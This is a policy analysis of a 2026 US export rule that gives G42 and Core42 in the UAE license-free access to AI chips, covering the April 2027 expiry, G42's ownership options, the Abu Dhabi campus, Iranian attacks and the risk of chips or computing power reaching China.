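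Some law firms gave other dates. Egan and colleagues wrote April 10, which is 270 days after the rule was published on July 14. Morgan Lewis wrote that the approval expires "270 days after April 6, 2027", which would be January 1, 2028, but this looks like a slip because the firm added in brackets that the 270 days run from July 10. Squire Patton Boggs and Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* counted from July 10, the day BIS filed the rule for public inspection, which gives April 6, the date in the published text. BIS did not say whether the permission lasts through April 6 itself, so a careful exporter would treat April 5 as the last safe day.

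### The condition about "U.S. companies"

BIS wrote in its introduction to the rule that if the two firms "fail to become U.S. companies on or before April 6, 2027", they will have to apply for approval to keep their status. This implies that they will not have to apply if they become U.S. companies by then.

However, the binding text is the note in Supplement No. 8, where BIS did not mention the companies' nationality. Under that wording, G42 could become an American company in March and still lose its approval if BIS gave no notice. BIS could also extend the approval without G42 changing anything. BIS seems very unlikely to withhold notice after G42 had done what the agency asked, but suppliers and lenders would want to see the notice.

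BIS did not define "U.S. companies", as Squire Patton Boggs and Morgan Lewis both noted. It described the eight American firms as "U.S.-headquartered", so it may have meant something different for G42, or it may have drafted loosely. The EAR contain at least two possible models. Their definition of a "U.S. person" includes any company organized under American law. For Chinese companies, BIS looks at where the company and its ultimate parent are headquartered, according to Mondaq's account of the May 2026 guidance. Press reports about G42's plans suggest another test, whether Americans own most of the shares.

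The choice of test matters because no simple change to G42 would satisfy all of them:

| Change to G42 | Organized under US law? | Headquartered in the US? | Ultimate parent headquartered in the US? | Mostly American-owned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One American company buys a majority | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Several American investors together buy a majority | No | No | Probably not | Yes |
| The same owners put a new US holding company above G42 | Holding company only | Holding company only | Possibly | No |
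| The same owners move G42's head office to the US | No | Yes | Possibly | No |

The "possibly" answers depend on whether BIS would treat a controlling Emirati shareholder as the ultimate parent.

BIS wrote that both G42 and Core42 have to become American. If BIS judged this by ownership, Core42 would probably qualify once G42 did, because it is a G42 subsidiary. If BIS looked instead at where each company was organized or had its headquarters, Core42 would have to restructure too.

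### Who owns and runs G42

Sheikh Tahnoon chairs G42, but press accounts differ on who owns or controls it. The Jerusalem Post, citing a Wall Street Journal report, wrote that he controls the company. Middle East Eye wrote that he owns it, while Just Security called it "state-run". According to TNW, Bloomberg named three other investors: Microsoft, the American private equity firm Silver Lake, and Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund worth $385 billion. None of these accounts gives the size of anyone's stake.

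Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024 and took a seat on its board. It also gained the right to audit how G42 used its technology, under an agreement that Microsoft said the US and UAE governments backed. Microsoft therefore already has an unusually close view of G42's operations, but evidently that was not enough for BIS to treat G42 as an American company.

### The reported talks on American ownership

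The Wall Street Journal reported on July 15, five days after the rule took effect, that Emirati officials had indicated G42 planned to become a US company owned mainly by American investors. It cited several people familiar with the discussions. Other outlets repeated the claim with different degrees of certainty. Just Security wrote that the officials had "reportedly promised" it. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) reported only that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to Americans, which need not mean a majority.

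In early September, Bloomberg reported that G42 had held exploratory talks about raising billions of dollars from outside investors, according to AGBI's *AI giants Humain and G42 look to raise outside capital* (2026). Bloomberg then reported in *Abu Dhabi's G42 Weighs US Ownership to Safeguard AI Chip Access*, published on September 4, that executives had discussed selling a majority stake to American companies. According to TNW's summary, the options included a single American majority shareholder or a new vehicle set up in the United States, and G42 had made no final decision.

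A G42 representative told Bloomberg that the company was focused on its long-term growth strategy and did not comment on confidential discussions or potential transactions. Neither G42 nor BIS appears to have announced a sale, restructuring or extension between then and early December, four months before the deadline.

The two September reports may describe one deal or two. G42 could raise money and give Americans a majority by issuing new shares to them. If Americans already held a fraction *u* of the company, they would have to invest more than (1 − 2*u*) times what G42 was worth before the deal. With a current American share of 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration, they would have to invest more than 80% of the company's value. Existing shareholders could also create an American majority by selling their own shares, but then they would receive the money and G42 would not.

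The chip deadline is also unlikely to be G42's only motive. Vijay Valecha, chief investment officer at the Dubai brokerage Century Financial, told AGBI that outside capital was the next logical step for Gulf AI companies that had so far relied on state backing. Without the deadline, G42 might still have looked for American investors, though probably not for majority owners.

### Six ways to keep the chips coming

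**Selling a majority to Americans** fits the press reports best, but it would require the biggest concession from the current owners, because Sheikh Tahnoon and Mubadala would have to give up most of a company central to the UAE's AI plans. They could try to keep control through shares with extra votes, but then BIS might doubt that G42 had really become American. BIS would also have to decide how far to trace the buyers' money, since American investment funds can manage money from the Gulf.

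Becoming American could make G42 less appealing to customers. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* explained that the Cloud Act, a 2018 US law, requires technology companies to hand over customer data subpoenaed in a criminal investigation, even if the data is outside the United States. Emirati ministries that chose G42 partly to keep their data under local control might object. Just Security expected G42's change of nationality to give the US government more oversight of the company.

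G42 might avoid the expiry by becoming a subsidiary of one of the eight approved American companies. BIS approved those companies' subsidiaries along with the parents, and set no end date for them. If Microsoft bought a majority of G42, for example, G42 could argue that it no longer needed its own entry. It would also gain access to STA, which it lacks today. BIS might reply that the expiry note was written specifically for G42 and still applied. The eight companies also have less reason than other buyers to pay for G42's chip access, because they already have their own.

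**A new American entity** could take two forms. G42's shareholders could exchange their shares for shares in a new US holding company, which would own G42. This would be cheaper than a sale, but BIS could easily reject it as cosmetic because the same people would remain in charge. Alternatively, the shareholders and American partners could set up a separate US company to buy and run chips in Abu Dhabi. BIS would have to add that company to Supplement No. 8. After April 6, G42 could not be an end user of the new company's license-free shipments, but it could probably still rent computing power from the company as a cloud customer.

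G42 has some American operations to build on. Semafor reported that G42 had been adding computing capacity in the United States. CFIUS, the government committee that reviews foreign investments, approved G42's investment in Cerebras, an American AI chip company. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee criticized that approval, citing fears that the UAE could be a conduit to China. CFIUS could also review a restructuring that gave Emirati investors control of an existing American business.

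**Moving the headquarters** would match the phrase BIS used for the eight American firms. If BIS looked at where executives make decisions, a new address would not be enough. The UAE would lose the head office of its leading AI company, and BIS would gain little if Sheikh Tahnoon still controlled the company from Abu Dhabi.

**Requesting an advisory opinion** is the route BIS prescribed for companies that don't become American. An answer can take 35 days, so a request would have to reach BIS by March 2, 2027 to be sure of an answer by April 6. Filing the request would not extend the approval, which under the note expires automatically without a notice from BIS. The rule does not stop G42 from applying earlier, which would reduce the risk of a gap in approval.

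In G42's favor, the State Department acknowledged progress on the company's "already operational Regulated Technology Environment", a secure setup for American chips, after a joint meeting in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The main obstacle is likely to be trust. Bloomberg reported in the story carried by Fortune that some Pentagon officials were skeptical in 2025 that G42 would fully separate itself from China.

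**Ordinary licenses** would still be available if every other attempt failed. Exporters may also be able to keep using the authorization that the Commerce Department announced in November 2025, which covers up to 35,000 chips, because the July expiry note applies only to the license-free approval and BIS normally issues licenses for four years. Part of that authorization may be unused if suppliers sent chips license-free after July.

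The drawback of licensing is delay. The UAE's first shipment of advanced Nvidia chips arrived on May 8, 2026, according to The National, more than five months after the November announcement. The war had disrupted supply chains by then, so licensing was not the only possible cause. A license would also let BIS bring back the quantity limits and security conditions it left out of the July rule.

**An extension by BIS** would be the simplest solution. BIS could publish a notice giving G42 and Core42 another year or removing the time limit, without first asking for public comments or deciding what counts as a US company. The State Department said after the March meeting that Washington remained committed to "continued UAE access to U.S.-origin AI chips, with demonstrable security compliance", and the administration that wrote the rule will still be in office in April.

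BIS could easily issue an extension, but it would be harder to defend because G42 would have kept its access without meeting the condition BIS had announced. Critics already argue that Washington received too little in return for the rule. Just Security expected political scrutiny to intensify if Congress changed hands in the November 2026 midterm elections, and Reuters later reported a Democratic victory. Congress could hold hearings, but it would need a new law to stop BIS. With no sale announced and so little time left, an extension or a favorable advisory opinion looks more likely than a completed change of ownership.

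### What expiry would change

From April 6, an exporter would need a license to ship any advanced computing item if G42 or Core42 was the ultimate consignee or an end user, even if the company had ordered and paid for it in 2026. Buying from AMD or Cerebras instead of Nvidia would not avoid this requirement, because chips from American designers are generally subject to the same rules.

The rules for **orders in transit** are less clear. When BIS tightens controls, it often adds a "savings clause" that lets goods already on their way to a port or airport leave under the old terms. It did not include one for April 6. Under the EAR, an export happens when an item leaves the United States, so a server that flies out on April 5 is arguably exported lawfully even if it lands two days later. But BIS described the approved companies in Supplement No. 8 as ones that may "receive" chips license-free,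 which could suggest that delivery must come before the deadline. A stop on the way adds risk, because sending a server on from a warehouse in Singapore could count as a new reexport. Sellers can avoid the problem by delivering before April 6 or getting a license.

**Chips already installed** could stay and keep running. The license requirement applies to exports, reexports and transfers, not to owning or using a lawfully delivered chip. BIS took a similar approach to installed chips in its May 2026 guidance.

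However, the in-country transfer rules could apply to G42 even if a server never moves. The EAR define an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country. G42 could move servers between its own buildings, but it would need a license to hand them to Core42 after the deadline. It could still sell them to Oracle or another approved company without a license.

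This also affects how G42 might become American. If investors buy shares in G42, the same legal entity still holds its chips, so there is probably no transfer. If G42 moves its servers into a new US company, the end user changes, and the new company needs either a listing or a license. G42 could therefore end up asking BIS about every chip it already owns if it creates a new company, even though that route looks simpler.

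**Servicing** would mostly continue. Technicians could repair the machines, and G42 could import ordinary fans, cables and power supplies as before. A replacement AI chip is controlled, but exporters might be able to use license exception RPL to swap a broken part for an equivalent one. They could not use it to replace old chips with a better model.

G42 could also still get new computing power. It could probably rent capacity in the UAE from Microsoft or Oracle without being on the list, and it would need no export license for chips it bought and used in the United States. But it would lose the ability to expand its own data centers in the UAE without asking BIS each time.

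### Leverage or a reason to stockpile?

TNW argued that no company can finance a data center campus of several gigawatts if it has to keep earning its access to chips. Lenders need to know that chips will be available for years, and G42 can currently promise them only until April 2027. This gives Washington influence over the company's growth. The September talks support this, since G42 was reportedly willing to consider giving up majority control, partly to protect its access to chips.

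The eight American companies' approvals have no expiry date, but they too depend on a list that BIS can amend at any time. BIS could also approve an Emirati-owned G42 without a time limit. TNW therefore went too far in calling American ownership the only arrangement that doesn't need renewing, one that turns a license into "a property right".

The threat to let the approval lapse is fairly weak. Washington has publicly promised the UAE continued access, a refusal would embarrass both governments, and G42 would still have licenses and rented computing power to fall back on. The only condition BIS attached concerns the companies' nationality, so the threat does little to address security and China, which worry its critics more. BIS can ask for other things before it gives notice, such as faster investment in the United States or closer monitoring, but the rule lists no such demands.

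The deadline also gives G42 a reason to buy early, because BIS set no limit on quantity and chips that arrive before April 6 can stay. Just Security wrote that companies like G42 can now buy "millions" of chips. The rule allows this, but that is far more than G42 could use by then.

At Just Security's ratio of chips to megawatts, the first 200 megawatts planned at the Stargate cluster would support about 70,000 chips. Commerce had already authorized half that number in November 2025. The draft deal of May 2025 would have given G42 100,000 chips a year, or about 74,000 over the 270-day license-free window. G42 could therefore have received roughly that many chips by the end of the window and had a place to run them.

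Beyond that, stockpiling gets expensive. Nvidia's chips are scarce, and they lose value in storage because the company releases a better generation about once a year. G42 also could not freely resell a surplus, since most other buyers in the UAE would need a license. G42 could plausibly buy tens of thousands of chips early, but filling the whole 5-gigawatt campus would take about 1.75 million, so it will still need BIS approval after April to do that.

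Repeated short extensions would preserve this influence, but each new deadline would give G42 a reason to buy early, and the campus would be harder to finance. A permanent approval would solve both problems but leave BIS with the blunter threat of taking G42 off the list.

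## What will the chips be used for, and how has the industry responded?

The largest planned site for the chips is the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, where G42 is building data centers for OpenAI and hopes to serve the Emirati government and customers abroad. As of early December 2026, neither G42 nor its partners appear to have announced that any part of the campus is running. The UAE's government and companies welcomed the July rule. The American companies involved have said little in public, and none appears to have announced a chip order or a lease because of the rule.

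### Who builds, supplies and uses the campus

The plan is for 5 gigawatts of data centers on 10 square miles, powered by nuclear, solar and gas. G42 is building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). It is named after Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank that is building AI data centers in the United States.

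Stargate UAE makes up a fifth of the campus. In September 2025, G42 was negotiating with five possible tenants for the rest, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025). Google and Microsoft were furthest along, but no tenant had signed.

| Part of the campus | Capacity | Chips | Users | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage of Stargate UAE | 200 megawatts | Nvidia GB300 | OpenAI | Due in 2026, with no announced opening |
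| Rest of Stargate UAE | 800 megawatts | Nvidia | OpenAI | Projected for January 2028 |
| Rest of the campus | 4 gigawatts | Nvidia, and possibly AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI were in talks in 2025 | Under redesign because of the Iran war |

It is less clear who will own the chips in Stargate UAE. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks large data centers, judges in *OpenAI Stargate UAE* that G42 is the likely owner and OpenAI the user. But Semafor reported in October 2025 that when Washington first licensed chip exports under that year's deal, it approved only American companies such as Oracle, so Oracle may own some of the chips.

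Who owns the building could also matter. *Stargate UAE*, an entry in the commercial directory Data Center Map, lists G42's affiliate Khazna as the developer. Khazna is not on Supplement No. 8, so a shipment to it could still need a license.

### What is running as of December 2026

On November 23, Epoch AI put the site's working capacity at zero and projected that two buildings with a combined 200 megawatts would be operational on December 1. The newest satellite image used for that estimate is from November 16, 2025, when both buildings were only partly built.

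Epoch reached its date by comparing the site with a similar data center in Ajman, another emirate, which is running more than a year late and is now due in December 2026. In the 2025 image, the Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind the one in Ajman but were going up faster. The comparison is reasonable, but the image predates the Iran war and can't show any delay the war caused.

G42 has kept its 2026 target but hasn't named a day. Published figures for the opening stage's capacity vary. Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* gave 250 megawatts and mentioned unconfirmed figures of 300 and 500 from officials. The best-supported figure is 200 megawatts, which both G42 and Epoch use. The first American chips reached the UAE in May, but the buildings, power and cooling may not have been ready for them.

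### How many chips the buildings could hold

Just Security estimates that 35,000 GB300s would fill a 100-megawatt data center, which is about 2.86 kilowatts per chip. Nvidia's standard GB300 rack holds 72 chips, so each rack would need about 206 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other overhead.

A second figure suggests that the chips need less power. SiliconANGLE (2025), citing Reuters, reported that the data center would house about 100,000 AI processors. That number is plausible for the first 200 megawatts, which would give each processor 2 kilowatts. If it referred to the whole 1-gigawatt cluster, each would use 10 kilowatts, which is far too much.

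| | At 2.86 kilowatts per chip | At 2 kilowatts per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Power needed for 35,000 chips | 100 megawatts | 70 megawatts |
| Chips in 200 megawatts | 70,000 | 100,000 |
| Chips in 1 gigawatt | 350,000 | 500,000 |

The two estimates may differ because Epoch treats the 200 megawatts as power for the computers alone, with cooling on top, while Just Security seems to treat it as power for the whole building. Cooling and other overhead would have to add 43% to the computers' consumption to explain the entire gap. That is high for a new data center, even in a desert, so rounding probably explains part of it.

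Both columns assume that every chip is a GB300, that the buildings are full, and that one "chip" means one AI processor. On those assumptions, Commerce's authorization of 35,000 chips for G42 covers 35% to 50% of the 200-megawatt first stage, and the July rule lets G42 or OpenAI bring in the rest without another license. If the authorization counted two-processor modules instead, it would fill the first stage on the higher power estimate.

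Epoch AI expects the first 200 megawatts to provide computing power equivalent to 253,000 Nvidia H100s, and the full gigawatt about 2 million. That is about eight times the computing power for five times the electricity, which implies that later buildings will use newer chips. The first stage alone would be about five times the Diffusion Rule's cap for the whole country, though that cap did not count chips bought by verified companies.

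Epoch's median estimate for reaching the full gigawatt is January 2028, nine months after G42's April 2027 deadline. Even in its optimistic case, in which work on eight more buildings began together in December 2025, that would happen in the third quarter of 2027. Suppliers would therefore ship many of the chips for the last 800 megawatts after the deadline.

### What the computing power is for

G42 presents the campus mainly as a place to run AI models for users in the region. In its November 2025 press release, *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports* (AAP), G42 promised "low-latency inferencing", or using trained models to answer requests with little delay. Shorter distances reduce the delay, so G42 stresses how many people live nearby. A cluster of this size could also train new models, but the public plans include less about training.

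Estimates of how many people the UAE could serve depend on the distance considered. Semafor counted 2.9 billion people within 2,000 miles of the country. G42 chief executive Peng Xiao claimed that Abu Dhabi could serve nearly four billion, "from Singapore to Milan", in remarks published by the Emirati newspaper Aletihad (2026). Both cities are well over 2,000 miles away, which helps explain the larger number. Neither figure measures demand, since most of these people will never be customers and many can already use AI services hosted elsewhere.

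The chips also have a domestic market. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said Stargate UAE, once complete, could connect every government agency and business in the country to the most advanced models. In April 2026, the government adopted a plan to use AI agents, which carry out tasks with limited supervision, in half of its sectors, services and operations within two years.

A person familiar with the project told Semafor in 2025 that G42 also wanted to host "digital embassies", where foreign governments would keep their data in the UAE to protect it from natural disasters and cybercrime. Countries with expensive land and energy might also save money this way.

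### How the UAE's government and companies responded

The UAE embassy in Washington welcomed the rule on the day BIS announced it. Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba called the UAE "one of the most steadfast US allies" in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba* (2026). *UAE welcomes US decision to upgrade its export control classification* (Ata, 2026) reported that he also pointed to the $23.8 billion American trade surplus with the UAE and predicted more joint research. *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips* (Varghese, 2026) reported that Minister of State Saeed Al Hajeri treated the decision as recognition of the UAE's own export controls.

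The UAE embassy's commercial attaché said of the rule, "We are all in on American AI and American technology," and added that the country was not hedging, as quoted in the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Commercial Attaché Discusses A:5 Designation, Pax Silica, and Expanding U.S.-U.A.E. Investment* (2026). That fairly describes the UAE's chip purchases but is less accurate for MGX's investments, which include the data center near Paris.

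In July, foreign trade minister Thani Al Zeyoudi told Bloomberg that the UAE was ahead of schedule on its $1.4 trillion investment pledge, according to The Next Web. The Business Council had made the same claim in June and put Emirati investment over the previous year at more than $100 billion. Spread evenly over ten years, the pledge would come to $140 billion a year, so the claim is true only if the schedule calls for less investment in the early years or the actual total was well above $100 billion.

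Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, defended the rule in July after addressing the Aspen Security Forum, an annual conference on American foreign policy. According to *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026), he argued that raising the UAE's export status would make AI more secure and called some commentary "inaccurate".

Al Kaissi called for a "verified and viable trusted control regime" at a private dinner with officials and business leaders in Washington on June 1, five weeks before the rule, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Tech Leaders Discuss Next Phase of Bilateral AI Partnership* (2026). He meant working export controls, physical security and cybersecurity. G42 hopes other countries will copy the system it has built to provide these protections. Core42 stands to benefit from this argument because it needs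 BIS to renew its approval by April.

At the Dubai AI Festival on October 26, Xiao said the UAE had a chance to reinvent itself as an exporter of intelligence instead of energy (Abigael, 2026, *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence*). He has in mind a business that would sell AI services abroad while the chips stay in Abu Dhabi. EconoTimes pointed out that G42's announcement of the project named no overseas customers and forecast no export revenue. The UAE government has not set a target for replacing energy exports with AI.

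### What the American companies have said and done

OpenAI told Reuters in September that it was making "good progress" on the infrastructure in the UAE. Nvidia, Oracle and Cisco did not answer Reuters' questions about the project, and SoftBank declined to comment, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The rule gave Nvidia and Microsoft much of what they had lobbied for.

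The evidence that AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm will supply the campus is mostly G42's stated intentions. In 2025 G42 was looking to all three for part of the campus's chips, and its November press release named them and Microsoft as companies with which it would expand its work. None of the three appears to have announced a sale to the campus since July, although G42 already owns a stake in Cerebras and could presumably agree on a sale with it quickly.

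Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and xAI, the five possible tenants from 2025, are all on Supplement No. 8. BIS has therefore removed the licensing obstacle for each of them. This may also have weakened G42's position as a landlord, because a company that can import its own chips can build its own data center in the UAE and has less need to rent G42's.

### Memory, electricity, money and customers

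Faster licensing does not help buyers get equipment that is in short supply. At the June dinner, speakers told the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council that a shortage of memory chips, which every AI server needs, was increasingly holding back data center construction.

Electricity should not be a serious obstacle for Stargate UAE, but it could become one for the whole campus. At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of current Emirati demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). On that basis, Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts would add about 1% to demand, and its full gigawatt about 5%. The campus also needs power around the clock, so batteries, nuclear plants or gas plants would have to take over from its solar farms at night.

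Reuters put the cost of Stargate UAE at $30 billion, while Epoch AI estimates $37.9 billion, including $7.6 billion for the first 200 megawatts. If every later gigawatt cost as much as Epoch estimates for the first, the whole campus would cost about $190 billion. That is half the value of the assets of Mubadala, one of G42's investors. The UAE could raise that much over several years, but G42 is already looking for outside capital, and its lenders will want to see signed customer contracts.

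OpenAI is the only company that has publicly committed to using a large part of the site. G42 also competes with Saudi Arabia's Humain, which plans 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2030 and 6 gigawatts by 2034. Humain's chief executive told Semafor in 2025 that its existing data centers, and those under construction, were sold out. That suggests strong demand in the Gulf, though the claim comes from a company trying to attract investors. G42 has the advantage for now because Humain still needs licenses for its chips.

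### Iran's attacks on Gulf data centers

Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon Web Services data centers in the UAE and a third in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and included a map purporting to show its location. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, one of Iran's main targets in the UAE.

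Work on the campus continued through the war, after the state-backed companies took steps to protect their workers at its height, according to the Saudi newspaper Al Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). But Emirati officials began reviewing the design soon after the first attacks. Six people, including an American official and several industry executives, described the likely changes to Reuters on condition of anonymity:

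- Stargate UAE would go ahead at its current site, with some added protection against missiles and drones.
- The other 4 gigawatts would probably be spread across several sites around the UAE.
- Some buildings could go underground, and facilities for military and other highly sensitive data could go inside mountains.
- Air defenses, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling could protect the sites.

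G42 replied that work was "progressing as planned" and that it continuously reviewed the details. This fits the sources' account, as they also expected the first phase to continue. Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a final plan, or how much it would add to the cost and the schedule.

The license exemption would still apply if the data centers were spread around the UAE, but the chips would be less suited to training large models, which works best when tens of thousands of chips sit close together with very fast connections between them. Answering users' requests is easier to divide among distant sites, so the new layout would suit G42's export business better than it would suit a company that wanted to train its next model in Abu Dhabi.

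The attacks probably do the most damage to the idea of digital embassies. G42 wanted to offer other governments a safe place for their data, but those governments now have to weigh the risk of a missile strike. Daniel Benaim, a former State Department official responsible for the Arabian Peninsula, told Reuters that the war had been an "economic earthquake" for Gulf states that had sold themselves as safe havens. Better defenses can reduce the danger, but customers will also want backup copies outside the Gulf, which makes the service more expensive and gives them less reason to choose the UAE.

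## Could China gain from chips in the UAE?

China could gain from American chips in the UAE even if none leave the country, because Chinese companies can rent computing power over a network. US export rules mostly allowed such rentals until November 19, 2026, and now require a license above a fairly low threshold. G42, the main Emirati recipient of the chips, worked closely with Chinese firms in the past. The most serious allegations against G42 rest on unnamed officials' accounts of intelligence that the US government has not published.

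### Smuggled chips, rented chips and shared know-how

The most familiar danger is that someone in the UAE could buy servers and smuggle them to China, as US officials suspect has happened elsewhere. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, described reports that the company Megaspeed made $12 billion in deals for Nvidia's chips and that some of them may have gone to China.

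Before any chips ship, a license application lets BIS see who will receive them, how many there are and where they will go. BIS can then refuse the license or require the buyer to report regularly on where the chips are. Without an application, the government has less information to compare with what it finds later. Exporters still file most shipments from the United States in a government database, but factories in Asia assemble many AI servers, and the database does not cover a shipment from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi.

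The July rule, though, probably did little to make smuggling easier. Smugglers tend to work through obscure companies, which still need a license in the UAE. The recipients listed in Supplement No. 8 are few and large, and they would risk losing their whole supply of American chips if they diverted any. Their hardware is also easy to count. The first stage of Stargate UAE, for example, would hold about 1,000 to 1,400 racks at 72 chips per rack.

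Renting chips is a more realistic route, and for years it was legal. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore usually rent the same chip in another country.

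BIS can use license conditions to block this route even where its general rules allow it. When BIS set terms for selling some chips to China itself in January 2026, it required the buyer to screen its customers and prevent unauthorized remote access, according to the Federal Register. BIS could have put the same requirements in every license for G42 and also asked for a list of G42's customers. The July rule removed that option for shipments that no longer need a license and didn't replace it. The conditions on G42's November 2025 authorization presumably still apply to the chips that arrived under it, so neighboring racks in Abu Dhabi could be under different terms.

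Know-how is harder to control than hardware, because a G42 engineer could send software, a trained AI model or a research result to a partner in Shenzhen without moving any servers. The EAR restrict the transfer of controlled American technology, but they generally do not cover what Emirati engineers develop without it. Licensing helps only indirectly, by giving officials a chance to examine a buyer's relationships and deny the license.

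The July rule widened this exposure slightly. Its exemption for approved recipients covers AI chips and related software and technology, according to the rule's text in the Federal Register. An American company could apparently share controlled technical information about the chips with G42 without a license, but G42 would still need authorization to pass it to China.

### What is known about G42's Chinese ties

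G42 once worked openly with Chinese companies. It ran a COVID-19 testing laboratory in Abu Dhabi with the genetics company BGI in 2020, and it built its own infrastructure with Huawei, according to Senate Banking Democrats. The US government has blacklisted both BGI and Huawei. Nobody seriously disputes these relationships, and G42 confirmed part of the Huawei account when it agreed to remove the equipment.

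How American intelligence agencies assessed G42's links to China is less certain. In November 2023, Mark Mazzetti and Edward Wong reported in the New York Times that the US was trying to separate G42 from China, and that officials feared American technology could reach Chinese companies or the Chinese state through the company. Such fears are weaker than evidence that this had happened, and the report relied largely on anonymous sources.

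G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, responded that he had not finished reading the story, according to a Fortune headline that Senate Banking Democrats cited. The next month, he told the Financial Times that G42 could not work with both sides and was phasing out Chinese hardware. He presented this as a commercial choice and did not concede that G42 had passed anything improper to China.

An October 2025 Financial Times headline said that China had "upgraded missiles using UAE technology" and attributed the claim to spies under President Biden. If the intelligence was right, technology had already reached the Chinese military through the UAE.

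Senate Banking Democrats wrote that officials had reportedly caught G42 providing "U.S. technology", while the newspaper's headline referred to technology from the UAE. If the technology was American and controlled, someone may have broken US export law. If Emirati engineers developed it independently, a stricter license for Nvidia chips would not have stopped the transfer. Either version would be a reason to distrust G42 with advanced computing, since a company willing to help China's military with one technology might help it with another.

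The public cannot check the intelligence. Agencies can misread intercepted messages, and officials who leak an assessment may leave out its caveats. But several newspapers found officials worried about the same company over several years, under an administration that was encouraging Microsoft to invest in it. Those officials had no obvious reason to invent a problem that would embarrass their own administration.

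G42's handling of its Chinese investments is another reason for caution. The company committed to divest them to get American technology. In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, had taken over G42's China fund. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee took this as a sign that G42 had tried to hide its ties to Beijing. The transfer separated G42 from the investments, which gave its managers less reason to favor Chinese partners, but the investments stayed under Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs G42 and oversees the group of firms that includes Lunate.

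The same Democratic report noted that G42 had been under evaluation for BIS's Entity List, which names foreign organizations that need a license for American goods. BIS eventually put G42 on a list of approved recipients instead. That decision gives some reason to doubt the earlier warnings, because the officials who made it could read the classified evidence. But they also had diplomatic and commercial reasons to approve the company, so the decision does not prove the warnings wrong.

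None of the cases the Senate Democrats collected involves smuggled AI chips or a Chinese customer using a G42 cluster. The cases bear more on G42's trustworthiness than on what the July rule makes easier.

### How strong are the safeguards?

G42 made a real concession by removing Huawei's equipment, because it had to replace working hardware. The removal reduced the risk that a Chinese supplier could spy on data centers full of American chips, but it doesn't affect who rents those chips or whom G42's engineers talk to. Microsoft's audit rights help address those two risks, but they cover how G42 uses Microsoft's technology, and G42 may run many chips unconnected to Microsoft.

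The Assurance Compute Framework, a monitoring system that G42 announced in February 2026, is aimed more directly at renting. G42 presented it as part of Pax Silica, a State Department effort to secure the AI supply chain. Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg told a congressional hearing that month that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture". According to TNW, American policymakers could use it to confirm that nobody was accessing G42's clusters in the UAE in breach of US export rules.

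When G42 announced the system, however, US rules still allowed most Chinese companies to rent chips. Even a perfectly accurate monitor could have detected a Chinese laboratory training a model in Abu Dhabi without finding a violation. The November rule makes the system considerably more useful because there is now a limit to check against.

The system has other weaknesses. G42 builds it, and Senate Banking Democrats objected that this lets the company shape standards to suit its own chip purchases. Helberg described it as covering clusters that G42 owns, which leaves out those owned by other companies. Login records may show only a shell company's name. Most importantly, Supplement No. 8 does not require the system, so G42 could scale it back without breaching the terms of its listing. G42 would be unwise to do so before BIS decides on its approval in April 2027.

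BIS also approves foreign data centers through its "validated end user" program, whose published conditions are much stricter. In August 2026, these required a record or credible plan of meeting physical, cyber and personnel security standards, and no ties to military or military-intelligence users, according to CustomsMobile. The requirement covered parent companies, subsidiaries and their staff. BIS could have copied these conditions into Supplement No. 8. It may have applied similar tests to G42 privately, but if so, outsiders cannot tell whether G42 passed them.

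The BIS officer posted in the UAE can visit sites and work with Emirati customs. This helps against smuggling, since the officer can check the racks in a building against the company's records. It helps much less against remote renting, because a rack looks the same whether its user is in Dubai or Beijing. The same officer also has to cover all the other American goods that pass through the UAE, one of the world's busiest trading hubs.

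The UAE could stop goods at the port under its own law. Federal Decree-Law No. 43 of 2021 requires permits for trade in listed goods that could contribute to weapons, including goods in transit. In the July rule, BIS praised the country's control system and said it covers military, chemical, biological, missile and nuclear items and "other sensitive items", but did not mention AI chips. The United States controls these chips under its own entries, which the multilateral regimes have not adopted. Unless the UAE has added them to its list, selling an AI server to China might be legal there, even though US law forbids it.

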